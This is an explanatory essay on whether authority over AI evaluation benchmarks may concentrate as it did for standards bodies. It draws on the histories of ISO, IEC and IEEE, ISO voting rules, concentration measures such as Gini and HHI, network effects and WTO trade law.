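# Will AI Evaluation Standards Consolidate Among a Few Institutions? The Precedent of ISO, IEC and IEEE

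## What does it mean for authority over standards to be concentrated?

A technical standard is a document that sets common rules or measurements for a product, process or service, so that different people can make things that fit together or reach the same level of safety. For bank cards, ISO/IEC 7810 fixes the dimensions, thickness and corner radius, and related standards cover the electrical contacts and magnetic strip, so a card from one country works in a cash machine in another. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) gives this example, along with shipping containers and the symbols on car dashboards.

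A standards body is an organisation that writes and publishes such documents by an agreed procedure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental organisation of national members, and its standards range from health to transport. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does the same work for electrical and electronic technology. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association of more than 533,000 individual members that writes standards as well as publishing journals and holding conferences. Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) of technology associations credits IEEE with the standards behind Wi-Fi and Ethernet.

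An AI evaluation suite, also called a benchmark, is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that measures what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. ImageNet, a well-known example, is a large collection of labelled photographs. A system names what is in each photograph and is scored on the labels it gets right. A suite's steward is the institution that maintains it, sets its scoring rules and decides when it changes.

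Whether a suite counts as a standard depends on the definition. ISO and IEC reserve the word for documents that a recognised body has approved by consensus, and most suites fail that test. The political scientists Büthe and Mattli use a wider definition that includes any rule from an expert body that governs quality or performance in law or in practice. It covers the work of consortia, which are groups that firms or other volunteers form outside the system of national bodies. Roberts and Ziosi use the narrow definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, but after interviewing 50 specialists they found that benchmarks and guidance from consortia and government institutes often work much like formal standards in practice, which favours the wider definition. They propose that a standard should describe how to evaluate a model and a suite should supply the actual test.

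As of 2010, ISO and IEC together accounted for about 85 percent of international product standards, according to the United States Studies Centre. Whether a few institutions could come to hold a similar position in AI evaluation depends partly on how ISO, IEC and IEEE gained their authority, and what happened to it as more countries joined and rival groups multiplied. It also depends on cost. If evaluation suites become cheap enough for almost anyone to create, authority over AI evaluation may spread out, or the new suites may go unused.

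### How a draft becomes an ISO standard

Countries take part in ISO and IEC through national bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States. Committees draft the standards, each on its own subject, and a national body chooses its level of involvement in each committee. Participating members, or P-members, must vote on the committee's drafts and contribute to its meetings. Observing members, or O-members, receive the papers and may comment. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 P-members and 25 O-members on the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. Each committee has one national body as its secretariat, which prepares drafts, manages the agenda and the comments, and nominates the chair.

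The procedure is in the *Directives, Part 1*, which ISO/IEC (2026) describe as the first single set of procedures for both organisations. The rulebook took effect on 5 October 2026, as ISO (2026) had announced to its members in May.

A new standard begins as a proposal, often from a national body. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must support it, and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must commit experts to the work. Those experts form or join a working group and write a draft. The whole committee then has at least eight weeks to comment, and revised drafts may follow until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus. Consensus here means general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It doesn't require unanimity, and the committee's leadership decides whether an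 objection amounts to sustained opposition.

Next comes a 12-week vote in which every national body may take part, including those with no place on the committee. The draft passes if it meets two conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes from P-members are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes are against.

The count excludes abstentions and votes against that lack technical comments. Suppose 21 of the 30 P-members voting and 14 of the 20 other national bodies voting are in favour. The draft meets the first condition, with 70 percent of the P-members' votes, but fails because 15 of all 50 votes, or 30 percent, are against.

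If a successful draft needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise national bodies vote again, either on a revised version of that draft or on a final draft. A final draft must meet the same two conditions, and national bodies have six weeks to respond. A project lapses if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless the committee obtains its one permitted extension of up to a year.

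A draft standard can still pass after losing a vote. ISO/IEC DIS 29500, a proposed standard for office documents, lost its first vote in 2007. Quality Digest reported that, after a meeting to work through the comments, national bodies had 30 days to change their positions, and the draft then passed with 75 percent of P-members in favour and 14 percent of all votes against.

Giving each country one vote disperses power widely at the ballot. But by the final ballot, a national body can only accept or reject the text, because ISO/IEC rules forbid technical changes at that point and hold comments over for the next review. The people who wrote the early drafts have therefore probably had more say over the content than the vote count suggests. The rules require secretariats and chairs to set aside their national positions, but outsiders can't easily tell how far they do.

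### Four powers that can sit in different hands

Authority over a standard includes at least the powers to write it, maintain it, get it adopted and have it recognised in law. An institution can hold one of these powers firmly and have little of the others.

Whoever writes a standard decides what it contains. In ISO, working groups and committees have that power. For an evaluation suite, it belongs to whoever picks the tasks and the scoring rule, which can be a single research team. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), a study of how machine-learning researchers use datasets, notes that building a large dataset takes so much time and labour that poorer institutions may be unable to do it. The entry cost of a standard or suite is the expense of creating and publishing it.

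Under new ISO and IEC rules, which ISO is due to start applying on 1 May 2027, each published standard carries a stability date, until which users can expect it to stay the same. The first stability period lasts at most five years, and the committee can extend it by up to twelve years each time it confirms the text. The committee can also revise, amend or withdraw the standard. Evaluation suites tend to age faster, because AI systems improve until the leading ones all score too high for the suite to separate them, which is known as saturation. The suite's steward can respond by adding harder tasks, but outsiders can also publish an alternative themselves, while a national body that wants to change an ISO standard has to go back through the committee. Outsiders published Fashion-MNIST, for example, as an alternative to MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits that researchers had come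 to see as overused and too easy.

Adoption means actual use by developers, researchers, buyers or regulators, and a committee cannot bring it about by vote. The committees working on shipping containers in the 1950s and 1960s could not agree on one size, so ISO published several. Companies then chose among them and over time settled on the 20-foot and 40-foot boxes that ships carry today, as the United States Studies Centre recounts. AI standards show a weaker version of this gap between publishing standards and getting them used. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described low uptake of international AI standards, with a few exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems.

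A dataset can also attract more users simply because it is already widely used, a tendency called cumulative advantage. Koch and colleagues observe that researchers have an incentive to choose datasets their peers already recognise, because a good result on a familiar test makes their work look more legitimate.

Recognition in law means that a statute, a treaty, a regulator or a public buyer gives a standard or its author official standing. A government can make a voluntary standard obligatory by citing it in legislation. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed, with broad exceptions, to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. The European Union's AI Act works less directly. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the Act, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with it. Some of the text of these standards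 comes from ISO and IEC, but Roberts and Ziosi report that in other areas international standards proved inadequate. ISO and IEC may therefore write much of the world's formal guidance on AI even though CEN and CENELEC hold the legal standing in Europe and most companies have not yet adopted the guidance.

Calling authority "concentrated" without naming the power is therefore ambiguous. The distinction matters especially for cost, because a fall in entry cost directly affects only one of the four powers, by letting more people write suites. Those suites still need someone to keep them up to date, users who prefer them to the familiar ones and, for official standing, a government that wants them.

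### Measuring concentration

Adoption is the easiest of the four to quantify, because one can count how often people use each suite. Two measures are common, and they can give conflicting results for the same data.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and economists use it mostly for incomes. It compares every suite with every other. If x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ are the amounts of use that n suites receive, then

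G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n × total use)

A value of 0 means that all suites get equal use, and values near 1 mean that one suite gets nearly everything. The Herfindahl index, or HHI, is simpler. Write each suite's share of total use as a fraction, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI is 1 when a single suite accounts for all use and close to 0 when use is spread across many small suites. Because the index squares each suite's share, large shares count for far more than small ones.

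If ten suites have 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 percent of all use, the differences between them, with each pair counted in both directions, add up to 1,244 percentage points. Dividing by 2 × 10 × 100 gives a Gini of about 0.62. For comparison, the highest national income Gini that Koch and colleagues cite from the World Bank is South Africa's, at 0.63. The HHI is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 plus smaller terms, or about 0.31, which is roughly what three suites of equal size would produce.

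Now ten more teams each publish a suite that nobody uses. The HHI stays at 0.31 because the new suites add only zeros to the sum of squares, but the Gini rises to 0.81. Each unused suite differs from each used one by the used suite's full share, which adds 2,000 points to the sum of differences and brings it to 3,244, while the divisor only doubles to 4,000. Yet every developer and researcher is running the same tests as before, and no steward has gained or lost influence.

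The entrants might do better than that. Suppose each takes 1 percent of all use, entirely from the leader, whose share falls from 50 percent to 40 percent.

| Situation | Suites | Gini | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten | 10 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Ten unused suites added | 20 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Ten suites added, each taking 1 percent from the leader | 20 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

In the last row, the leader has lost a fifth of its use to newcomers, so the HHI falls. Most people would call this authority spreading, but the Gini is still higher than it was at the start because the field now has many very small suites.

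Whether new entrants have opened up the field therefore depends on whether they took any use from the incumbents. Counting suites or computing the Gini can give the wrong answer. In the second row, the number of suites doubles, which wrongly suggests that the field opened up, while the Gini wrongly suggests that it closed.

Researchers can reduce the problem by filtering their data. Koch and colleagues count only datasets that someone other than the creators has used at least once, so datasets that everyone else ignored don't affect their Gini coefficients. They also multiply the coefficient by n/(n − 1) to correct a bias in small samples, which would turn the 0.62 above into 0.69. The filter helps, but only to a limited extent. In a field with thousands of recorded uses, ten datasets with one outside user each would pass it and still raise the Gini almost as much as ten with none.

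The HHI is the better guide to whether newcomers have displaced anybody, but it depends on whether one counts suites or stewards. If one institution were steward of both the 50 percent suite and the 20 percent suite, the HHI would be 0.51 across stewards and 0.31 across suites. Shares of use also don't reflect legal requirements. If a regulator made a suite with 1 percent of all use the test for entering a market, that suite could matter more to a company than the leading one, but neither the Gini nor the HHI would change.

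## How did ISO, IEC and IEEE gain their positions?

In 1900 no permanent international organisation wrote standards for industrial products. By 2010 ISO and IEC accounted for the great majority of international industrial standards. They reached this position over most of a century, mainly by making agreements with other bodies.

Those terms took four forms. In a merger, two bodies become one. In a division of territory, each body keeps to its own share of the work. In a joint committee, separate bodies do one piece of work together. In absorption, one body takes over work that others were doing, or approves a text that others wrote.

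| Year | Step | Form | Effect on the number of centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Electrical engineers found IEC | New body | One international centre, for electricity only |
| 1918 | Five American societies set up a common standards committee, now ANSI | Joint committee | One place to approve American standards, but the societies keep writing their own |
| 1926 | National bodies form a general federation, ISA | New body | Two international centres |
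| 1944 | Allied countries form a wartime committee, UNSCC | New body | Three, two of them dormant |
| 1946–47 | ISO replaces ISA and UNSCC | Merger | Two |
| 1947 | IEC joins ISO as its electrical division | Division of territory | Still two in practice, with separate fields |
| 1963 | Two American engineering societies become IEEE | Merger | One large society in place of two |
| 1971 | ISO starts calling its output "International Standards" | Absorption | Some writing moves from national bodies to ISO |
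| 1987 | ISO and IEC create JTC 1 for information technology | Joint committee | One committee in place of competing ones |
| 1991 | ISO and the European body CEN sign the Vienna Agreement | Division of territory | Two bodies, with less duplicated work |
| 2002 and 2008 | IEEE signs agreements with IEC and then ISO | Absorption and joint work | All three bodies remain |

Two accounts cover the early steps in detail. *Coordinating International Standards* (Yates and Murphy, 2007) is based on the minutes of the American standards committee and on ISO's archives. ISO's *Friendship Among Equals* (1997) consists mostly of interviews with people who had worked for the organisation, some of whom were recalling events from fifty years earlier. Where the two disagree, the minutes are probably more reliable.

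### Electrical engineers go first

Telegraphs and electric power gave engineers in different countries a reason to want the same units. They argued about units at a series of international congresses from 1881, and the 1904 congress in St Louis called for a permanent commission. Two groups acted on the idea. Scientists from the national physical laboratories, which only a handful of countries had, met among themselves and finished most of their work on units by 1908, but they never founded a lasting organisation. The other group, mostly engineers with professional and commercial interests, founded IEC. Britain's Institution of Electrical Engineers organised the founding, with help from the American Institute of Electrical Engineers (AIEE).

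The British organisers sent draft rules to 33 delegates from 13 countries, who met in a London hotel in June 1906. Under the rules they agreed, each country had one vote and was represented by a committee of its technical societies. A government chose the committee only where no such society existed. IEC would publish a decision as its own only if the vote was unanimous, and otherwise it would list which countries had voted for and against. A country therefore risked little by joining, because the others could not outvote it.

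Büthe and Alshadafan suggest in *The International Electrotechnical Commission* that timing also made IEC easy to create. The field was young, and a common standard created many profitable opportunities and closed off few. Companies had more to gain from agreeing on a standard than from getting the one they preferred. IEC also had no predecessor to displace. By 1911 it had too many projects to discuss in one meeting, so it began handing them to specialised technical committees, a structure that ISA and ISO later copied.

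### One committee for American engineers

National standards bodies had to exist before they could form a general international organisation. British engineering societies formed the first in 1901. In the United States, the American Society for Testing Materials (ASTM) and four engineering societies (civil, mechanical, electrical and mining) set up the American Engineering Standards Committee in 1918. It later became the American Standards Association (ASA) and then ANSI. The committee's founders complained in their draft constitution that many groups were writing standards, each by its own rules and often without consulting everyone affected.

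They disagreed about who should run the new committee. Samuel Stratton, director of the government's National Bureau of Standards, wanted the Bureau to be the national standards body and the committee to advise it. Comfort Adams, the Harvard professor who chaired the committee, wanted to admit trade associations and individual companies. When he estimated that this would mean about a thousand members, a colleague replied that a committee of that size would never reach any conclusions. Most of the societies' representatives preferred to slowly add a few non-commercial societies.

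Lack of money helped Adams win. The Carnegie Corporation turned down a request for funds in 1921, saying that industry ought to do the work, and an appeal for voluntary gifts from companies cost nearly as much as it raised. The committee's secretary, Paul Agnew, had seen in Europe that national bodies were funded by dues from member companies and trade associations, and the Americans admitted both as members.

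The 1918 committee only partly consolidated American standard-setting. From 1919 its governing board could only approve standards, while separate committees wrote them. On commercial subjects, neither producers, consumers nor general interests could hold a majority of a committee's seats. The founding societies also kept the power to write standards of their own. In 1946, although the United States had a single national representative, the societies were still asking whether ISO could consider standards that ASA had not adopted.

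### A weak federation and a late committee

Charles Le Maistre, who was secretary of both IEC and the British standards body, spent much of the 1920s trying to build a general counterpart to IEC. He drafted a plan for a federation that would publish standards in English and French, and in inches and metric units. The Americans thought the draft put too much weight on creating international standards, and they pressed for a body that would mainly exchange national ones. The constitution adopted in 1926 for the International Federation of the National Standardizing Associations (ISA) largely followed their view. ISA was to propose international standards only once it had considerable experience.

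ISA never overcame the split between countries that used inches and countries that used metres. It planned separate committees for inch and metric screw threads. The American body, short of money again, put off joining until October 1929, less than two weeks before the stock market crash. Accounts differ on how far the inch countries belonged to ISA. According to the minutes that Yates and Murphy use, the British body was in charge of the inch committee from the start, but according to ISO, Britain joined just before the Second World War. In both accounts, ISA was in practice an organisation of continental Europe.

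ISA's administration was also fragile. A Swiss engineer named Huber-Ruf ran it almost alone from his home in Basel, where his family helped to draft, translate and copy the documents. ISA produced some useful results, including an agreed ratio between the inch and the millimetre, the position of the soundtrack on cinema film and the paper sizes that include A4. But one of its founders, a Norwegian named Heiberg, told ISO's General Assembly in 1976 that it had never met its founders' expectations. When war stopped international communication, ISA's president closed the secretariat and left the Swiss in charge of its affairs, and IEC also went dormant.

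In 1943 the British, Canadian and American standards bodies began planning a wartime replacement. The United Nations Standards Coordinating Committee (UNSCC) opened on 1 July 1944, with Le Maistre in charge of its London office. "United Nations" then meant the Allied countries, and neither enemy nor neutral states could join. The founders set the committee up for two years, after which they would review whether it was still needed, and gave it no authority to issue standards.

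The committee came too late to do much for the war. In May 1945, after the fighting in Europe had ended, the American body had only just agreed to the committee's work on radio interference, shellac and textile testing. But the problem it was meant to solve was real. *The Economist* estimated that year that differences between British and American screw threads alone had added at least £25 million to the cost of the war.

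### London, 1946

Three international organisations now existed on paper. One member of ASA's council asked why they could not revive ISA. The chairman answered that ISA might be hard to continue because enemy countries had belonged to it. Yates and Murphy suggest that a new body probably also appealed because the United States had played only a small part in ISA and would be much more central to its replacement.

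Delegates planned ISO at meetings in New York in October 1945, Paris in July 1946 and London from 14 to 26 October 1946, where 65 delegates represented 25 countries. The longest argument was over whether ISO could set standards. Percy Good, who led the British side, held that only national bodies could do that. He wanted ISO only to report each year which countries had accepted which standards. His reasons became clearer when a Chinese delegate suggested a way to handle metric and English measures, and Good replied that Britain would take no part in any such discussion.

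The planned name, International Standards Coordinating Association, reflected the British position. Willy Kuert, a Swiss delegate, recalled that his side fought against the word "coordinating" because it was too limited. The delegates eventually dropped the word and allowed ISO to publish recommendations for international standards as long as no member objected. They also chose to have a national body administer each technical committee. According to Yates and Murphy, this preserved the fiction that only national bodies established standards, and helped win them over.

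Because ISO was built around national standards bodies, countries without one could not join at first. Harold Osborne, the American who chaired the New York meeting, wanted to let these countries form a group just for ISO, much as IEC allowed. He thought it unfair to shut out developing countries, but the other delegates overruled him.

Closing down ISA was harder than planned. Huber-Ruf argued that he was still ISA's general secretary and that its council members had no authority to act because their terms had expired. He also asked for a senior post in the new organisation. The delegates abandoned the joint ISA and UNSCC conference on its first morning and immediately opened another in UNSCC's name alone. ISA's members then concluded that their federation had ceased to exist in 1942. ISO was therefore hardly a merger in law, but it was one in substance, since about two-thirds of the 67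 technical committees it created at its founding continued the work of ISA committees.

Other disputes could have sunk or delayed the agreement. Geneva beat Montreal by one vote to become the headquarters. The Soviet Union wanted Russian to have the same status as English and French, but settled for doing its own translations. It was more accommodating here than in the talks on the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, from which it withdrew. In the United States, ASTM sent ASA's leaders a letter that raised several objections, including one to Geneva, and asked for more time. Agnew replied that 25 countries had already overlooked many minor points to get this far. ASA ratified the constitution on 22 November 1946 and warned the other members that it would ask for changes later. Denmark supplied the fifteenth ratification, the last one needed, on 23 February 1947.

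### IEC keeps its field

ISO's constitution provided for "technical divisions", which its drafters designed partly so that IEC could join ISO without dissolving. In June 1947 ISO's council recorded that IEC was ready to act as ISO's electrical division if it could keep its name and technical procedure. IEC kept electrical subjects, and ISO took most others.

The arrangement between ISO and IEC removed a possible rival for each without requiring either to give up any work. Several American delegates who designed ISO also belonged to IEC, so they had little reason to want a takeover. Yates and Murphy note that IEC gave up budgetary autonomy on paper, but it never became a department of ISO. Büthe and Alshadafan treat it as a separate organisation that has led its field continuously since shortly after 1906.

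Day-to-day relations between ISO and IEC were poor at first. Roger Maréchal, who joined ISO's staff in 1949, remembered that any mention of IEC in the office was like a storm blowing up. ISO's first secretary-general, Henry St. Leger, did not want help from Le Maistre, who was still running IEC. But the two organisations shared a building and understood that they had to present a united front to outsiders.

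ISO and IEC later made similar agreements with more specialised bodies. In 1986, for instance, they signed a memorandum with the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) on areas of shared interest. In some fields, ISO and IEC did only part of the standards work because governments had their own organisations. The International Civil Aviation Organization took over some of the work on aircraft standards, although ISO also had an aircraft committee.

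### From recommendations to international standards

ISO published only two documents in its first five years and 57 in its first ten. It called them Recommendations, and businesses did not refer to them directly. Committees reconciled existing national standards, and national bodies were then supposed to revise their own standards to match. At this stage, ISO had an international membership but very little authority of its own.

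ISO members approved about 1,400 documents in the 1960s, up from roughly 100 in the decade before, and ISO's small central office could not keep up. At the 1964 General Assembly in New Delhi, the Dutch member asked for a study of ISO's future, and members set up a committee to strengthen the office. St. Leger resigned as secretary-general, and ISO spent eight months without a replacement. The Council removed the next secretary-general in 1968. His successor, the Swede Olle Sturen, found too little money in the accounts to pay his salary, so the Swedish standards body paid it until the end of the year.

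*Resilience in Technical Standardization* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) includes a study, based partly on interviews with eleven current and former ISO officials, which finds that no crisis ever truly threatened ISO's survival. Officials have some reason to remember it that way. Sturen's own account suggests that ISO was in serious trouble, even if nobody had proposed closing it.

During the same years, some committees began writing standards that no country had, such as the one for shipping containers. The United States had proposed the container committee and brought its national standard as a first draft, including a design for the corner fittings used to lift a container by crane and secure it on ships and trains. Railways handled containers differently from country to country, so the committee first agreed on the loads a fitting must survive. In 1965 a container with the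 American fittings failed the test in Detroit. A small group that included executives from major companies then designed a stronger fitting, and buyers started ordering it almost at once. Vince Grey, the committee's secretary, said they had not been trying to confirm what existed.

A group chaired by Sturen to study the organization's future recommended calling the results of ISO's work "International Standards" instead of "Recommendations", and ISO made the change in 1971. ISO attributed its growth in these years to expanding trade and to demand from multinational companies, regulators and standards bodies in developing countries. Sturen told the Council in 1975 that, with Recommendations alone, ISO had been "hardly anything more than a federation of national bodies".

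The new name mattered because governments and international organisations could now refer directly to an ISO text. It changed where people wrote standards more than who wrote them, since national bodies still ran the committees and sent the experts. In one subject after another, these bodies stopped using separate national texts as their starting point.

### Computers cross the boundary

IEC covered electrical subjects and ISO covered the rest, but computers were hard to classify. ISO set up a committee on computers and information processing, TC 97, in 1960, and IEC had one in the same field. The two committees met in Milan to divide the work. According to Grey, who worked with TC 97, the IEC side expected to go through a list and share out the topics. Bob Chollar, a National Cash Register executive who chaired TC 97, refused, saying that the codes computers use internally and to communicate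 formed one subject. IEC accepted his proposal that it take plugs and power supplies and ISO keep all the codes.

Grey thought later events proved Chollar right. But he had been on the winning side, and the settlement did not last. By the 1980s ISO and IEC were again both writing standards for information technology. *Standards Update* (Hill, 1992), a guide for users of the Unix operating system, describes several confusing, simultaneous processes in which IEC dealt with equipment and ISO dealt with areas such as programming languages and storage media.

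In 1987 ISO and IEC formed their first joint committee, Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), by merging ISO's TC 97 with IEC's TC 83 and an IEC group known as 47B. According to ANSI (2017), the aim was to avoid duplicate or incompatible standards. Hill writes that the confusion lasted until late 1988, perhaps because the new arrangements took time to settle. ISO's and IEC's procedures differed so much that JTC 1 needed its own rulebook. Common ISO/IEC directives and a supplement have since replaced it. The subcommittee on AI is part of JTC 1.

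Ending the overlap between ISO and IEC did not give them control of the field. The most ambitious project in JTC 1's early years was Open Systems Interconnection, a set of standards for communication between computers. Governments, large customers and manufacturers supported it, but the Internet spread on different standards. According to JTC 1's own *SD 2 History*, only a few useful remnants of the project survived. Industry consortia also multiplied from the early 1990s. The legal scholar Contreras, reviewing Yates and Murphy's *Engineering Rules* (2019), argues that a history centred on a few large bodies works well up to about 1950 but cannot account for the late twentieth century.

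### Agreements with Europe

Europe could have become a rival centre. Its national bodies had a regional organisation, CEN, and in the early 1970s ISO's members outside Europe worried about its intentions. Raymond Frontard of the French standards body became CEN's chairman in 1972 and argued against competing with ISO. European bodies paid 43 percent of ISO's contributions and supported 80 percent of its technical committees, while CEN's budget was one-sixteenth the size. Frontard said they had so much influence in ISO that they should look there first for the standards they needed. He thought CEN should step in where ISO could not succeed, where Europe needed a result sooner, or where its countries had to apply a standard together.

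After heated discussion, CEN's members adopted a similar formula in 1973. CEN would help them prepare and publish identical national standards, and would not set up a separate European layer to compete with ISO's. Frontard later wondered whether he had been too timid, because CEN kept growing. The European single market made CEN even more important, since the European Union wanted standards to support its regulations.

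ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991. It lets either body lead on a shared project while the members of both vote on the text, so that one draft can become both an international and a European standard. IEC has a separate agreement with CENELEC, CEN's electrical counterpart. These agreements reduce duplication, but CEN and CENELEC can still write their own standards when an international one doesn't meet their needs, as they are doing for parts of the AI Act.

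### IEEE takes another route

IEEE grew out of two professional societies. The older one, AIEE, had helped to found both IEC and the American standards committee. The Institute of Radio Engineers (IRE) served the newer field of radio and electronics. Both published journals, held conferences and wrote standards, and as electronics spread, their interests increasingly overlapped. According to IEEE-USA InSight, IRE grew faster from the 1940s and became the larger society in 1957.

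AIEE approved a merger with IRE on 18 June 1962, and IRE approved it on 10 July, according to Physics Today's *IRE+AIEE = IEEE* (1962). Members voted for it by 29,464 to 4,383 in AIEE and 36,221 to 5,489 in IRE, or about 87 percent in favour in each, according to *To the voting members of the AIEE and IRE* (1962). About 63 percent of IRE's eligible members voted, which *IRE Members Approve Merger with AIEE* (1962) called unusually high. IEEE began on 1 January 1963 with 150,000 members. Some opponents of the merger left and founded a few new organisations, including the Society of Broadcast Engineers, according to MDWiki's *Institute of Radio Engineers*.

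IEEE's members are individuals, not national delegates, whereas JTC 1, as Hill explains, has no individual or corporate members. An IEEE committee can therefore publish a standard that people use around the world without asking any national body to vote on it. ANSI also accredits IEEE to develop American standards. In 1998 IEEE reorganised its standards work as the IEEE Standards Association, citing globalisation and rapid changes in the market, according to the association's *Driving Technology Forward for More Than a Century*.

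IEEE still had reasons to want ISO's and IEC's names on its documents, and at first it had to go through a national standards body to get them. The IEEE 802 working groups, which write the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards, would publish a standard and pass it to the British national body. The British then submitted it to JTC 1 for accelerated approval. In *Information on the "ISO/IEEE Partner Standards Development Organization (ISO/IEEE PSDO) Cooperation Agreement"*, Haasz and Thompson (2008) complain that ISO's edition came out well after IEEE's. IEEE kept the copyright and continued to maintain the text.

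IEEE signed an agreement with IEC in October 2002 under which a standard can carry both logos. In April 2008, ISO announced an agreement that allowed IEEE to submit standards directly and provided for joint projects, at first in information technology, transport systems and health informatics (ISO, 2008). By 2017, IEEE and IEC had published 22 standards that they had written together. These took 46 months on average, and the slowest took 77.

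Some of IEEE's work thus became international standards, while IEEE kept the power to write and maintain it. According to the IEEE Standards Association, if IEEE and IEC members vote differently on a joint draft and cannot reconcile their positions, each organisation keeps the copyright in its own documents and may finish the standard alone.

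## Why do standards gather around a few bodies?

ISO, IEC and IEEE made agreements to avoid overlapping work, but these don't explain why companies and governments accepted the arrangement, since any group of engineers could have published a rival standard. Scholars point to three main causes: people benefit from using the same standards as others, a trusted procedure takes years to build, and governments give some bodies special legal status.

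### Using what others use

When each new user makes a product more valuable to the existing ones, economists speak of a network effect. Telephones are the usual example, and many standards work in the same way. Suppose a standard is worth its own merit, measured in points, plus ten times the share of other people using it. An incumbent standard has 80 percent of users and a rival has the other 20 percent:

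value of the incumbent = its merit + 10 × 0.8 = its merit + 8

value of the rival = its merit + 10 × 0.2 = its merit + 2

A user of the incumbent standard will switch only if the rival's merit is more than 6 points higher. The lead the rival needs rises with the incumbent's share, from 2 points when the incumbent has 60 percent of users to 8 points when it has 90 percent.

Users can therefore get stuck on the worse standard, which economists call lock-in. Suppose the incumbent's merit is 5 and the rival's is 8. People on the incumbent get 13 points each and would get only 10 by switching alone, although they would get 18 if everyone moved to the rival together. The rival's existing users would do better to join the majority.

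This calculation doesn't include the cost of writing the rival standard, so even if writing it became free, it would still need a lead of more than 6 points. Free entry could make success harder for each challenger. If ten rivals split the 20 percent equally, each would need to be more than 7.8 points better than the incumbent. Lower writing costs help mainly by allowing more attempts, one of which might be good enough to achieve the required lead.

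In 1904 fire crews came to Baltimore from as far away as New York to fight a fire that destroyed much of the city. Most of them could do little, because their hoses didn't fit the hydrants. American towns used more than 600 different coupling threads. A national standard followed in 1905 but took decades to spread, according to Büthe and Witte (2004), in *Product Standards in Transatlantic Trade and Investment*. One reason may be that a town's hoses had to fit its own hydrants every day but its neighbours' hydrants only in a disaster, so a town that changed first paid for new equipment and got little in return.

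One solution is for everyone to agree on a standard before committing to different ones, or to switch together afterwards. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, describe this as a coordination game. Each of two countries would most like both to use its own standard, but would rather adopt the other's than have no common standard. Failing to coordinate can be expensive. In 1999 NASA lost a $125 million Mars spacecraft, and the press widely blamed a contractor that had worked in English units while NASA's laboratory used metric ones.

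Companies trying to coordinate also need a place to do it, and they have reason to choose the committee they expect the others to attend. This may be the most important link between network effects and standards bodies, because network effects otherwise draw people to a standard rather than to the organisation that wrote it.

Network effects are weaker where groups of users rarely deal with each other. North Americans print on letter-size paper and most other people use A4. Büthe and Mattli (2010) observe in *Standards for global markets* that hardly anyone noticed the difference until it became common to send files abroad. What matters to users is how many of the people they deal with use a standard. An incumbent with 80 percent of the world's users may have almost none in a particular country or trade, and there the rival is the safe choice.

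### The price of a reputation

Publishing a standard costs much less than convincing strangers that the process behind it was fair and competent. To do that, a new body needs rules, staff, experts willing to attend its meetings and a record of standards that worked. Most of this spending is what economists call a sunk cost, meaning the body can't recover it if it fails.

A fixed sunk cost would limit the number of standards bodies, but that limit would rise with demand. If a credible body costs $10 million a year to run and users will pay $40 million a year in total for standards, there is room for four bodies, or eight if demand doubles.

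The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that some industries can stay concentrated even as their markets grow. Where companies can attract customers by spending more on quality or advertising, a larger market makes that spending more worthwhile because it can win more customers. The leaders spend more, and newcomers have to match them. If the doubling of demand also raises the cost of a credible body to $20 million, there is still room for only four. Sutton called these costs endogenous because the competitors' own decisions determine how high they go. His evidence came from food and drink industries, where he found that heavy advertising could keep even very large national markets concentrated.

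Spending on procedure probably does for a standards body what advertising does for a firm. According to the World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations*, ISO's need for agreement among both experts and countries can make its work slower and more expensive, but also more representative and more likely to last. Delimatsis and colleagues describe how ISO, as its membership spread, created a committee for developing countries in 1961, a training programme for them in 1985 and later a series of five-year action plans. A new body that claimed to represent the whole world would have to offer something similar.

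ASTM, one of the American societies that founded what is now ANSI, shows how long a standards body's reputation can last. It began in 1898 by working on the reliability of steel rails, and in 1908 it adopted a formal process that balanced the interests of manufacturers, users and the public. American industrial dominance helped its standards spread abroad. ASTM kept its technical reputation when American manufacturing declined, and it now has 30,000 members from 150 countries.

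The budgets are small, however. In the early 2000s ISO's core budget was about $20 million a year and IEC's was about $3 million, although companies and national bodies paid for much of the work by sending experts. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's core standards, runs on about $7 million. It was founded in 1986, yet the World Bank counts 7,661 IETF standards, slightly more than IEC has produced since 1906. IETF saved money by making decisions over email, and it built trust by requiring that standards work in real software. But regular participants spend about nine hours a week on IETF work, and IETF estimates that they need 15 to 20 years to feel they understand its processes well.

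Differences between countries also suggest that costs alone don't limit the number of bodies. Büthe and Witte count more than 700 standards organisations in the United States, while Germany has one dominant body, DIN. Several American organisations often publish competing standards for the same product, so they don't just cover different subjects. Sutton's argument allows a larger market to stay concentrated, but the American market didn't. Government policy explains part of the difference. Germany subsidises and regulates DIN, whereas most American standards bodies receive neither subsidies nor public oversight.

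### A place in the law

The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade took effect on 1 January 1995, the day the organization began work. The WTO's *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2014) explains that the agreement aims to stop regulations, standards and testing from creating unnecessary obstacles to trade.

Article 2.4 covers technical regulations, which are mandatory rules for products. If a government needs such a regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, the government must base its regulation on all or part of that standard. It may depart from the standard if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* lists national security, health, safety and environmental protection among the legitimate aims.

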